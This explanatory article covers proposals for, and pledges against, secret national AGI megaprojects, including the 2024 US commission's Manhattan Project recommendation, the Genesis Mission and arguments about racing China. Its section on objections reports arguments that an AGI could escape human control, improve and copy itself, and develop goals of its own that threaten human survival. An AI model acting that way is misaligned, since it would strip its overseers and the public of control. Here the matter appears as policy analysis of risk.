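# Declarations forgoing secret military megaprojects for artificial general intelligence

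## What a secret national AGI project is and what forgoing one means

A secret national AGI project is a state's effort to build artificial general intelligence as fast as it can, with speed taking priority over cost, while hiding the project's existence, purpose or progress from other countries. A declaration forgoing such a project is a government's public promise not to pursue one. The usual model for such a project is the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Interest in such promises grew after 2024, when a US congressional commission recommended a similar program for AGI.

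Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses a stricter definition that replaces "nearly all" with "all". The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) each use their own definition, because the editors chose not to impose one. Most of those definitions describe a system that performs important tasks at or above human level, across a general rather than a narrow range, and with some autonomy. None of these elements has a numerical threshold, so a government could deny in good faith that it was building AGI while building something its rival would call AGI.

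Frontier AI is easier to make promises about than AGI. The term covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, which excludes software that only guides a missile or only reads X-rays. Whether a model is at the frontier depends on how it compares with other existing models, so nobody has to settle what counts as human-level thought.

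Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, but the US federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence of any kind, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* website announces a "race for Super Intelligence" and advertises a competition for schoolchildren on the same page. The "Super Intelligence Force" in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) is a task force, not a branch of the military. A foreign analyst who read these phrases in the usual sense could mistake ordinary AI policy for a crash program.

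Building a frontier model takes compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents (multiples of one Nvidia H100 chip) or by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government of plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts, but the order was revoked in January 2025. An H100 performs at best about 10^15 operations a second, so a run of that size would take 10,000 of them nearly four months at full speed. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The weights fit on a few disks, though the chips used to train them fill buildings. A state could let foreigners count its chips and still guard its weights closely.

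A declaration is a public political commitment by a state about its own conduct, made without a treaty, parliamentary ratification or enforcement by a court. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made one in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* noted that the incoming president might keep to it or hold back, and that a more formal agreement would still need to define autonomy.

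A confidence-building measure, as diplomats use the term, is a more tangible step, such as advance notice or a site visit, that lowers a rival's fear of hidden preparations without limiting anyone's forces by treaty. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh suggests one as a first deal between the United States and China. Each would be transparent about its AI progress and accept verification at its large data centers. Marsh sees it as an advantage that this would not in itself restrict what the United States can do.

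### What "Manhattan Project for AI" runs together

People use the phrase "Manhattan Project" loosely when they talk about AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) cites both the 2024 commission, which wanted a new program, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who in February 2025 described the AI race already under way as "Manhattan Project 2". People have also applied the phrase to a government science program that publishes its list of projects. The 1940s project combined government direction, a military purpose and secrecy, but these later uses differ in who directs the work, what it is for, and how much of it is concealed.

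The Manhattan Project was state-directed, military and secret. A declaration would be meant to rule out an AGI project with all three properties. No public evidence shows that such a project exists.

The science program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It is state-directed, largely civilian and open. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing, with over $5 billion in federal commitments. Universities lead 168 of the projects. American officials still compare its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, and *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, repeated the comparison in its headline. Chinese readers therefore saw the label that people in the field fear most applied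 to a program whose size and participants are public.

A military program can be open too. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced its AI plans in a press release, Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. The underlying memorandum (Department of War, 2026) names seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including one on AI agents for battle management. It has the urgency of a crash program. The secretary writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that an AI system does not do what its makers intend. But the aim is to use AI across the armed forces, and the text contains no plan for the military to train its own AGI. Some initiatives are in classified annexes.

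Companies do military work that outsiders see only in part. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that the news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain. By September 2026 the Pentagon was deploying frontier models tuned for military use and preparing to move its classified work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Private firms built the models, the military was the customer, and the public knew of the relationship but not its terms.

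The remaining case is a company that develops a model for the commercial market and keeps it secret. This is the most common kind of concealment in frontier AI development. The leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and outsiders learn what those models can do when the companies choose to tell them. Marsh writes that a significant proportion of AGI development already happens in secret. Marsh gives no measurement, but the existence of unreleased models supports the general point.

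Direction is the hardest of the three properties to determine, because a state can take charge of a project without owning it. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how this might happen in the United States. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept national defense contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government used this authority to take up the available computing power for its own project, nobody else could do a frontier training run, though the companies would formally remain private. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this. A state might also post guards and security engineers at a company to protect its weights without deciding what the company builds. Observers abroad could find it hard to distinguish this from state direction.

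### Secrecy about existence, purpose and progress

A state can keep different aspects of an AGI project secret. It can hide the program's existence, so that rivals do not know to look for it. It can admit to the program but hide its purpose, as when officials describe a data center as serving hospitals and universities but do not disclose that it also trains models for the army. Or it can disclose both the program and its purpose but hide its progress, including how capable the newest model is and how soon the next one will be ready.

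Marsh separates two suspicions that could break a deal between the United States and China. One is that the other side has undisclosed chips, perhaps in a "black site" data center. The second is that it uses disclosed chips to train models the deal does not allow. A complete list of the world's AI chips would do much to settle the first suspicion but almost nothing to settle the second, which would require a way to tell what known chips are being used for.

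Secrecy about progress does damage even when everyone knows a program exists. Kreps and colleagues disagree about what makes the approach to AGI dangerous. Kreps blames the long period of ambiguity before it arrives, when states know little about each other's capabilities and intentions and so miscalculate. If so, a government that announced its AGI project and then said nothing for three years would have removed only part of the danger. Brundage, in the same volume, thinks the problem is the speed of the race. If that is right, states that were completely open about their progress would still cut corners in their haste.

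States also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to surprise attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor, lists concealing AGI facilities as one way to convince an enemy that a strike on them would fail, and transparency as one way to convince it that a strike is unnecessary. Concealment and transparency conflict at any given site, but a government can reduce the conflict by acknowledging a program and its purpose while keeping the layout of its facilities secret.

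### What a state could promise

No standard text of a declaration exists, but the distinctions above suggest three pledges a state could make. The first is to keep its frontier AI work civilian. The second is to declare the work by telling other states that each program exists and what it is for. The third is to let others check the declaration through visits, monitoring or some other access. Only the third would let outsiders see the work's progress, and only if they had access to the models as well as the buildings.

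The Pentagon's 2026 strategy shows how a country could keep one of these pledges without keeping the others. If the United States had made all of them beforehand, publishing the strategy would have kept the promise to declare, at least for everything outside the classified annexes. The strategy would have broken the promise to stay civilian, because on its first page the secretary orders an "AI-first" fighting force. The promise of access would also have gone unmet, because publishing a memorandum does not let anyone into a data center. Under the strategy, the Department of War also intends to use the computing platform that the Genesis Mission is building for science. A program can therefore have civilian management and a civilian budget and still supply the military.

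Taken literally, a promise not to run a "secret military AGI project" rules out only a project that is both secret and military. A government could keep this promise while running a military project openly, or a secret civilian project that it planned to hand to the army later. Separate pledges would close those gaps, but each would require the state to give up more.

A pledge that covered only government laboratories would also not cover most frontier AI, including the strongest models, which companies have not released. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observed that AI differed from the Manhattan Project in that the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment were all private. That is still true. Companies build today's leading models, and Gibbons compares their chief executives' power over what to release with a president's sole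 authority to launch nuclear weapons. A government could also easily get around such a pledge by using commercial models. The Department of War wants the newest ones in its own systems within 30 days of public release, and an army with that kind of access has little need for its own laboratory.

A pledge could instead cover training runs, whoever carries them out. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, works toward something like this, with institutions that would assure governments that no frontier training runs take place without their knowledge and oversight. To make such a pledge reliably, a government would first need to know about the training runs in its own country. The American duty to report large training runs lapsed with the 2023 order, and Marsh warns that unless oversight comes soon, Washington may lose its ability to track the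 frontier. A company that hid its best model for commercial reasons could then make its government's declaration false without the government knowing.

As of early December 2026 no state appears to have issued a declaration of this kind, though one made in a little-watched forum could have been missed. Some Chinese statements come close in tone. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that countries should be cautious and responsible in developing and using military AI, to avoid strategic misjudgment and arms races, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Nine days earlier a foreign ministry spokesperson had called for the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", according to People's Daily's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Both remarks describe how states in general should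 behave, and neither commits China to anything about its own programs. The United States has published a great deal about what it is building, but has not promised that nothing else exists. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the UN General Assembly agreed in 2025 to hold informal exchanges the following year on what military AI means for peace and security, a much broader subject than whether a state may build its most capable models in secret.

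## The 2024 US commission proposal for a Manhattan Project-style program

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress, recommended that the United States start a national program to reach AGI. Congress set up the commission in October 2000 to study what trade and economic ties with China mean for American security. The leaders of both parties in Congress appoint its twelve members, who hold public hearings, receive briefings (some classified) and publish a report every year. The commission cannot fund a program or order an agency to begin one, and Congress can ignore its advice.

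The commissioners made 32 recommendations and listed the AGI program first among the ten they thought most important. All twelve voted to approve the report. Because they voted on the whole document, including its advice on product recalls and cheap parcels from China, it is hard to tell how many of them were enthusiastic about the AGI program.

### The wording of the recommendation

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) advises Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that is "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that merely equalled people would meet the first half of this definition, but only something close to superintelligence would meet the second, so a program built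 on this wording would have no clear point at which it had succeeded.

The commissioners then list two specific actions. The first would have Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, and a one-year contract gives a company little reason to build a data center. With multiyear contracts, the government could promise to remain a customer long enough for companies to build.

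Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items in "the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules under the Defense Production Act for which orders suppliers fill first. Orders rated DO go ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and orders rated DX go ahead of both. Suppliers generally have to accept rated orders, and they pass the rating on to their own suppliers, so a DX order for servers also gives priority to the server maker's order for memory chips. The Pentagon reserves the DX rating for a small number of programs, including parts of the nuclear arsenal.

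Suppose a chipmaker can produce 100,000 AI chips in a quarter and receives a DX order for 60,000 of them. Its commercial customers would have to share the other 40,000, whatever they offered to pay. The rating doesn't increase the supply of chips, so a program that relied on it would grow partly by taking chips from the private companies it was meant to work with.

The commission named no budget, deadline or lead agency. It also did not settle who would own the finished system or who would check that it was safe. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong's Reuters story from the day the proposal was published, noted that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies.

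### Whether the program would have been secret

Of the three properties of the original Manhattan Project (state direction, military purpose and secrecy), the commissioners clearly asked only for state direction, and only in the form of money and priority. They gave the secretary of defense a role in purchasing but stated no military use for AGI. The recommendation contains nothing about secrecy, such as a request for a classified program, a hidden site or limits on what companies may publish.

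The name "Manhattan Project" suggested a secret military program. The Washington Times (2024) described the commission's model as "the secret World War II-era crash project" that developed the first nuclear bomb, and a reader in Beijing could easily have understood the name the same way.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, described a looser arrangement in a February 2025 interview with Axios. He said the program "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He cited the Apollo program alongside the Manhattan Project and said both were contracts with industry.

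Kuiken is right about the contracts. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb. Both projects used contractors, but NASA broadcast Apollo launches on live television, while most Manhattan Project workers did not know what they were making. The use of contractors is therefore weak evidence of how much a government intends to hide.

The AGI program would have begun in public, since the commission published the proposal and Congress would have had to debate it. The executive branch could then have signed classified contracts under the same broad authority. In effect, the commission proposed a crash program and left others to decide whether it would be secret. A president could have adopted the proposal and also promised other countries not to run a secret military AGI project, provided that the contracts stayed unclassified and the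 purpose stayed civilian.

### The case for racing

Kuiken told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States therefore had to move first. The commissioners argue more generally in their report that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first to arrive, will tip the balance of power in its favor and benefit economically far into the century. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the full chapter on the subject, adds that Xi Jinping has seen the advantage of seizing the "high ground" in innovation and has funded programs to do so. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the countries first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the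 Pentagon.

When Axios asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken said that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He acknowledged the risks and said the country would have to confront them along the way. His preference for American democracy does not address loss of control, because a system that nobody can control is dangerous whichever government paid for it. The preference is a strong argument, at least for Americans and their allies, if one of the two governments is bound to have AGI.

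Kuiken's most distinctive argument was that the program had to start before the evidence was in. He told his fellow commissioners to assume that China might at any time turn out to be further ahead than they thought, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce it. The commissioners show the same reluctance to rely on warnings elsewhere in the 2024 report, where they ask for a classified assessment of whether US intelligence can still spot the civilian signs that China is preparing for war, such as stockpiles of oil and food, now that China publishes less.

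The strongest case for racing assumes that someone will build AGI, that the first to build it may gain a lasting advantage, and that the United States may not learn in time that China is close. Racing would waste money if China turned out to be far behind, but waiting could mean never catching up if China turned out to be close. On this argument, the second mistake is much worse, so the United States should race even if it thinks a Chinese lead unlikely.

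The argument holds only if racing does little harm beyond its financial cost. If the race itself raises the chance of an accident or a war, racing without need is also a grave mistake, and comparing the two mistakes no longer settles whether to race.

The evidence that China might win a race to AGI was mixed. In the summary of their 2024 report, the commissioners judged that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. Their summary of the technology chapter does not mention AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely complained in The Obsolete Newsletter of "threadbare evidence". Two months after the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model nearly as capable as the best American ones, and Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful".

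R1 showed that American observers could misjudge Chinese progress, but DeepSeek is a private company that published the model's weights. Watching China's published work more closely would have reduced that kind of surprise with little effort. An AGI crash program addresses a different problem, a Chinese project that outsiders cannot see. Kuiken's argument from surprise is therefore the one that a declaration could weaken most. If each country could see enough of the other's frontier work to rule out a sudden leap, it would have less reason to race on suspicion alone.

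### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 before the commission proposed one. He made the prediction in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that circulated widely among people who work on AI. He reasoned that officials would watch AI improve, realize that it could decide wars, and refuse to leave it with startups that could not keep a foreign intelligence service out of their computers.

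Aschenbrenner thought the AI companies might work for the government much as Lockheed Martin does, through contracts or a joint venture, and did not expect the government to buy them outright. Kuiken later described a similar arrangement, but Aschenbrenner envisaged more secrecy, with the leading researchers moving to a secure location and finishing the work inside a SCIF, a room built for handling classified information. He predicted this secrecy and also thought it necessary, because a lead over China would be worth little if China could steal the model weights. Gladstone AI, a consultancy, later drew up a security blueprint for a project of this kind, partly because it feared sabotage by foreign states.

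His argument gives a reason for secrecy that the commission's recommendation does not. Anyone who believes that the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage must also want to stop the second from copying it, and will be tempted to hide the whole project as well as secure the model weights. An open crash program could therefore become secret without anyone having planned it.

As of December 2026, the forecast date has not arrived. The Pentagon has become a large customer of the leading companies, as Aschenbrenner expected. There is no public evidence that the government has moved the companies' researchers to a secure site or taken over their training runs.

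### What Congress and the commission did next

Congress appears not to have created the program. In February 2025 lawmakers were busy with reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget bills, and Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up afterwards. Congress's closest response was in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Pentagon to form a steering committee to study the future of advanced AI, including AGI, but does not direct anyone to build AGI.

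The commission seems to have dropped the idea, at least in public. None of the published key recommendations in USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) concerns an AGI program. On AI, the commissioners wanted export-controlled chips to carry tracking technology and American firms to rent the most powerful chips to Chinese customers through the cloud instead of selling them. They used the language of a national race only for quantum computing, for which they proposed a "Quantum First" goal for 2030.

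The quantum proposal is more careful than the AGI one was. It sets a date and names three fields in which to achieve an advantage (cryptography, drug discovery and materials science). The commissioners also openly state the assumption behind Kuiken's argument from surprise. They presume that China is racing toward a quantum computer able to break codes and is "likely concealing the location and status of its most advanced efforts", and they recommend significant funding on that basis. A state can prompt a crash program abroad by hiding its work, or merely by being suspected of hiding it.

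One of the commission's ten key recommendations for 2025, on "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", is in a classified annex. It could concern AGI, but it could as easily concern something else, since the commission placed it in a chapter on Chinese manufacturing, next to proposals on biotechnology, chip controls and quantum computing. The annex is hardly evidence of a hidden AGI program, because a recommendation is only advice. But a Chinese analyst who had read the 2024 report would notice that the commission classified a technology recommendation a year after calling for an AGI race.

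The commission published USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November 2026, with Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes its 30 recommendations and mentions no AGI program. The AI proposals it describes include security reviews of Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) before Americans use them in sensitive settings. Another proposal would require companies that export advanced AI chips to China to show that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. Like the DX rating, this is meant to direct scarce chips to American AI first, but it is a milder measure and relies on export law.

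Kuiken's emphasis had also shifted. In August 2026, when the commission published a paper on how China uses data, he called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", according to Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a hostile Chinese retelling of a Reuters story.

The commission's view of the competition with China had changed, which may explain the shift. In *Two Loops*, commission analyst Luong (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but argues that China is pursuing something else. The Chinese term often translated as AGI means broadly capable AI, not necessarily AI that equals a human mind. Chinese policy aims to spread such systems through factories, logistics and public services, and to improve them through use. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this approach or adopted it because it lacks chips. American companies used far more computing power in 2025. The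 largest American training run Luong lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 33 times as many operations as the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

If Luong is right, the United States and China are pursuing different goals, and the case for racing to a single breakthrough is much weaker. Some of the case remains, because China is short of chips and could change course once it had them. The commissioners described signs of that risk in their 2026 report. According to Stan (2026), in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*, they wrote that China's army was trying to get Nvidia's best chips and that the gap in computing power was "substantial", largely because of American export controls. On that view, keeping chips away from China is a cheaper way to stay ahead than a new Manhattan Project.

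### The Genesis Mission

Meanwhile, the executive branch had adopted the Manhattan Project comparison for its own purposes. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" without announcing a program, but the Genesis Mission, the government's AI program for science, has a budget and deadlines.

The executive order of November 2025 directs the Department of Energy to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories into one system, the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers are to use it to train AI models on scientific data and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of laboratory work. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. In December 2025, the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

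Genesis is not an AGI program by the commission's definition, because the order sets no goal of matching or surpassing human minds in general. Its budget is also small. The first 278 projects share about $5 billion, or about $18 million each if the department divides it evenly. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, about 70 times the Genesis figure. Much of that paid for data centers that serve ordinary customers, but the difference is still too large for Genesis to be a serious attempt to overtake the companies.

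AI agents that can plan and carry out research in many fields would have much of what people mean by AGI, and a government that later wanted an AGI program could start from the platform, laboratories and company agreements that Genesis has put in place. If the platform moved from hundreds of scientific projects to a few very large general-purpose training runs, analysts abroad could reasonably take that as a sign that its purpose had changed.

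The existence of Genesis is public, and its purpose largely is too. Anyone can read the executive order, and universities, which publish most of their research, lead the majority of the projects. Progress is harder to follow because the participating laboratories include Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which design and maintain American nuclear weapons, and national security is one of the mission's stated aims. Outsiders can see which university is using AI to look for new battery materials, but not what the weapons laboratories do with the same tools.

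## Objections to a Manhattan Project-style program

Critics objected to the commission's proposal within a day of its publication, for different reasons. Some doubted that China was racing to build AGI. Others thought that nobody could control the system such a program would build, and some supported the goal but not a Manhattan Project as the way to reach it. A promise to forgo secret projects would satisfy only some of these critics.

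### Whether China was racing

On the day the report came out, the commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong 2024). The journalist Garrison Lovely, who called the evidence for this claim threadbare, searched the report for support, including its 793 pages and 344 endnotes. Lovely found a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

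As evidence of China's aims, Lovely cited the State Council's 2017 AI plan, the source of the often-quoted goal of leading the world by 2030. The plan sets a target of one trillion yuan for the Chinese AI industry, which Lovely put at about $190 billion in today's money. A commercial forecast already had the Chinese market reaching $155 billion by 2030. The target is consistent with a government that expects a large industry, but it is far below what many forecasters expect from AGI. However, the plan was seven years old when Lovely cited it and predated ChatGPT by five years. Chinese leaders could have changed their aims since then without announcing it.

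Lovely also listed technical mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". These mistakes do not seem to undermine the strategic case, since someone can confuse a chatbot with its underlying model and still be right that AGI would upset the balance of power. But they weaken the commissioners' authority, because they suggest that nobody who knew the field had checked the draft. That matters for the claim about China, because the commissioners offered so little other support for it.

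The missing evidence counts less against Helberg if the commissioners had evidence they could not publish. They receive classified briefings, so they may have known more than they wrote. But Kuiken's own explanation suggests that he relied on an assumption. The Washington Times (2025) reported that at an event in May 2025 he said of the Chinese, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", and that Americans should always assume so. No search could refute this assumption, because a search would also find nothing if China hid its work well.

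American governments have raced against exaggerated threats before. Lovely cites the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four, while the United States had dozens. An essay in Common Dreams makes a similar point about the original Manhattan Project, whose scientists kept working after the German threat had largely subsided.

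Politicians kept repeating Helberg's claim. At a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Representative Krishnamoorthi said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". Specialists have mostly disagreed, at least about the Chinese government. Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told the same committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use and that AGI was not their goal. VandeHei (2026) writes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that officials in Beijing care most about adoption that they can monitor and steer. Luong reached much the same conclusion in research for the commission itself.

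None of them thinks that China is indifferent to AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the experts interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), says Chinese leaders care about AI far more than any other technology. Their main policy is "AI+", meaning AI plus manufacturing, AI plus scientific research and so on. Sheehan thinks they differ from Americans in that they do not read every new result as a sign of how close AGI is.

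The evidence on Chinese companies is different, and it has changed since Lovely wrote. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder seems devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who admits to being an outlier, told Thompson that Moonshot, another leading developer, also names AGI as its goal. Other firms talk on earnings calls about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to catch up with American ones in this area. By November 2026, the developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

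The same writer's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they expect AGI to be a very valuable product but not to settle the contest between great powers. They and the officials who oversee them would then have less reason to hide the work.

A company's pursuit of AGI also differs from a state crash program. OpenAI pursued AGI for years without Washington running a Manhattan Project. A declaration would concern whether the Chinese state directs the work and whether the army backs it, and the sources conflict on this. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, says that all the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no military links. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is more skeptical, and its joint report of November 2026 includes an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese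 military's Cyberspace Force. Military links alone would not prove much, since American AI companies have Pentagon contracts too, but "little or no links" now looks too confident.

The committee also calls China's regular release of open-weight models a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent. This hostile reading fits poorly with a secret sprint to AGI, because foreigners can regularly gauge the progress of a country that keeps publishing its models, even if its laboratories hold back their best work.

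Helberg's claim was badly supported when he made it but has since become partly true. Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has made AGI a national goal or is running a crash program, open or secret.

### Whether anyone could control the result

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, called the race to AGI a "suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024). He defines AGI as a system better than people at general problem solving, and argues that it would therefore also be better at AI research and could improve and copy itself very quickly. Nobody knows how to predict or control such a system, or how to give it goals that match our own. A race would leave no time to find out, and would tempt each side to hand more and more decisions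 to the AI. The winner would therefore have a system it could not control, perhaps one already running its power grid or nuclear forces.

Tegmark overstates his case when he accuses the commissioners of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. Their recommendation does not discuss control, which is a serious omission but not fraud. He also overstates how far experts agree, citing the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who signed a 2023 warning about extinction but kept building AGI. They may have thought the danger was manageable, or that someone worse would build AGI if they stopped.

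His argument can hold without a consensus, as long as no reliable control method exists and the feedback loop between AI and AI research is fast enough. The second condition looks much less speculative now than in 2024. Chow reports that by June 2026, Anthropic was describing its Mythos model as edging closer to recursive self-improvement.

Kuiken answered, in comments to Axios (2025), that the country would confront the risks along the way. His colleague Randall Schriver worried more about being "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead. People made aircraft safe by dealing with risks as they came up, and that approach is sensible for most technologies. It works when the early accidents are survivable and there is time to learn from them. Tegmark denies that either condition holds for artificial general intelligence, so Kuiken's answer assumes the point in dispute.

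Supporters of a government project can draw a better argument from Hastings-Woodhouse's report, which proposes four priorities and seven safety features for a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. The first priority is to keep assessing how hard the alignment problem is and whether the project is on course to solve it. A single project with a comfortable lead could use some of that lead to proceed more cautiously. Competing companies find this harder because each fears that the others will use the time to overtake it.

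But an assessment is useful only if someone can stop the project when the result is bad. The commission wanted a program "dedicated to racing", and a president who had justified it to the country by warning that China was close would find it very hard to stop. The plan in Hastings-Woodhouse answers Tegmark only if the project is much less of a race than the commission proposed.

In public, some Chinese officials seem to share this worry. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements, including a January 2025 warning by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang about "reckless competition among countries". In November 2026 Xinhua and the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried an article warning that AI might develop goals of its own during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. An earlier *Qiushi* essay had made the same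 point. Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, though jacquesthibs adds that it contained no call to slow down. Such statements are easy to make, and a government that hoped to slow its rival would make them too, but they are still some evidence against the claim that only Americans would ever want to slow down.

Secrecy might also make AI harder to control. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, who leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and expect to use the results. If the US government moved that research into a classified program, the Chinese laboratories would probably keep building AI but have less safety research to copy.

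### Apollo as the better model

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept most of what the commission wanted. Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They consider American leadership in AGI vital and would spend heavily on it, but they would copy the Apollo program rather than the Manhattan Project.

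Chessen and Martell write that both historical programs took about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) a year, or around $100 billion in today's terms. That figure fits the peak years better than the average, since the Manhattan Project cost roughly $2 billion in all, which is nearer 0.25 percent of US GDP from 1942 to 1945. Kuiken's proposal is much smaller. The Washington Times reports his estimate as $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, less than a third of what Chessen and Martell's benchmark implies for a single year. A program on that budget could buy priority and some coordination, but it could not outspend the big technology companies.

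The two models cost about the same, so the choice between them depends on how the government would run the program. The Manhattan Project was a classified military program with a single intended use, while Apollo was a public, civilian program that involved schools, universities and industry across the country. Chessen and Martell want an AGI program that would help small businesses adopt AI, fund technical approaches that companies neglect, expand the power supply and pay for safety research.

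Some opponents argue first that people adopt a technology only if they trust it, and that nothing would make Americans more suspicious of AI than secret, militarized and centralized development. As evidence, they say nuclear power has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost the public's confidence through its association with the bomb. This evidence is weak, because high construction costs and the accident at Three Mile Island also hurt the American industry, and France built its bomb in secret but later got most of its electricity from reactors.

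Their argument about power is stronger. They write that democracy depends on spreading power out, and that a secret central project would put AGI in the hands of a few people. Common Dreams adds the historical example of atomic scientists whose objections to military use went unheard under wartime secrecy. Defenders of a government project can fairly reply that AGI would otherwise be in the hands of a few company executives whom nobody elected, while voters can at least remove a president. But voters can remove a president over a program only if they know what it has done, so this reply supports only an open government project.

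Chessen and Martell also hope that presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific endeavor would lower the risk of conflict with China. Apollo is an odd precedent for reducing conflict. After the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy chose the Moon as a goal because it was a contest the United States could win. Chessen and Martell count "U.S. space dominance" as part of Apollo's legacy and offer their own plan as a way to compete.

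American openness about Apollo did not make the Soviets open about their own Moon program. In 1964 Soviet leaders approved a secret program to land a cosmonaut on the Moon, and they did not admit to it until 1989, long after it had failed. But openness did allow Kennedy to propose a joint Moon mission at the United Nations in 1963, which he could not have done while denying that the American program existed.

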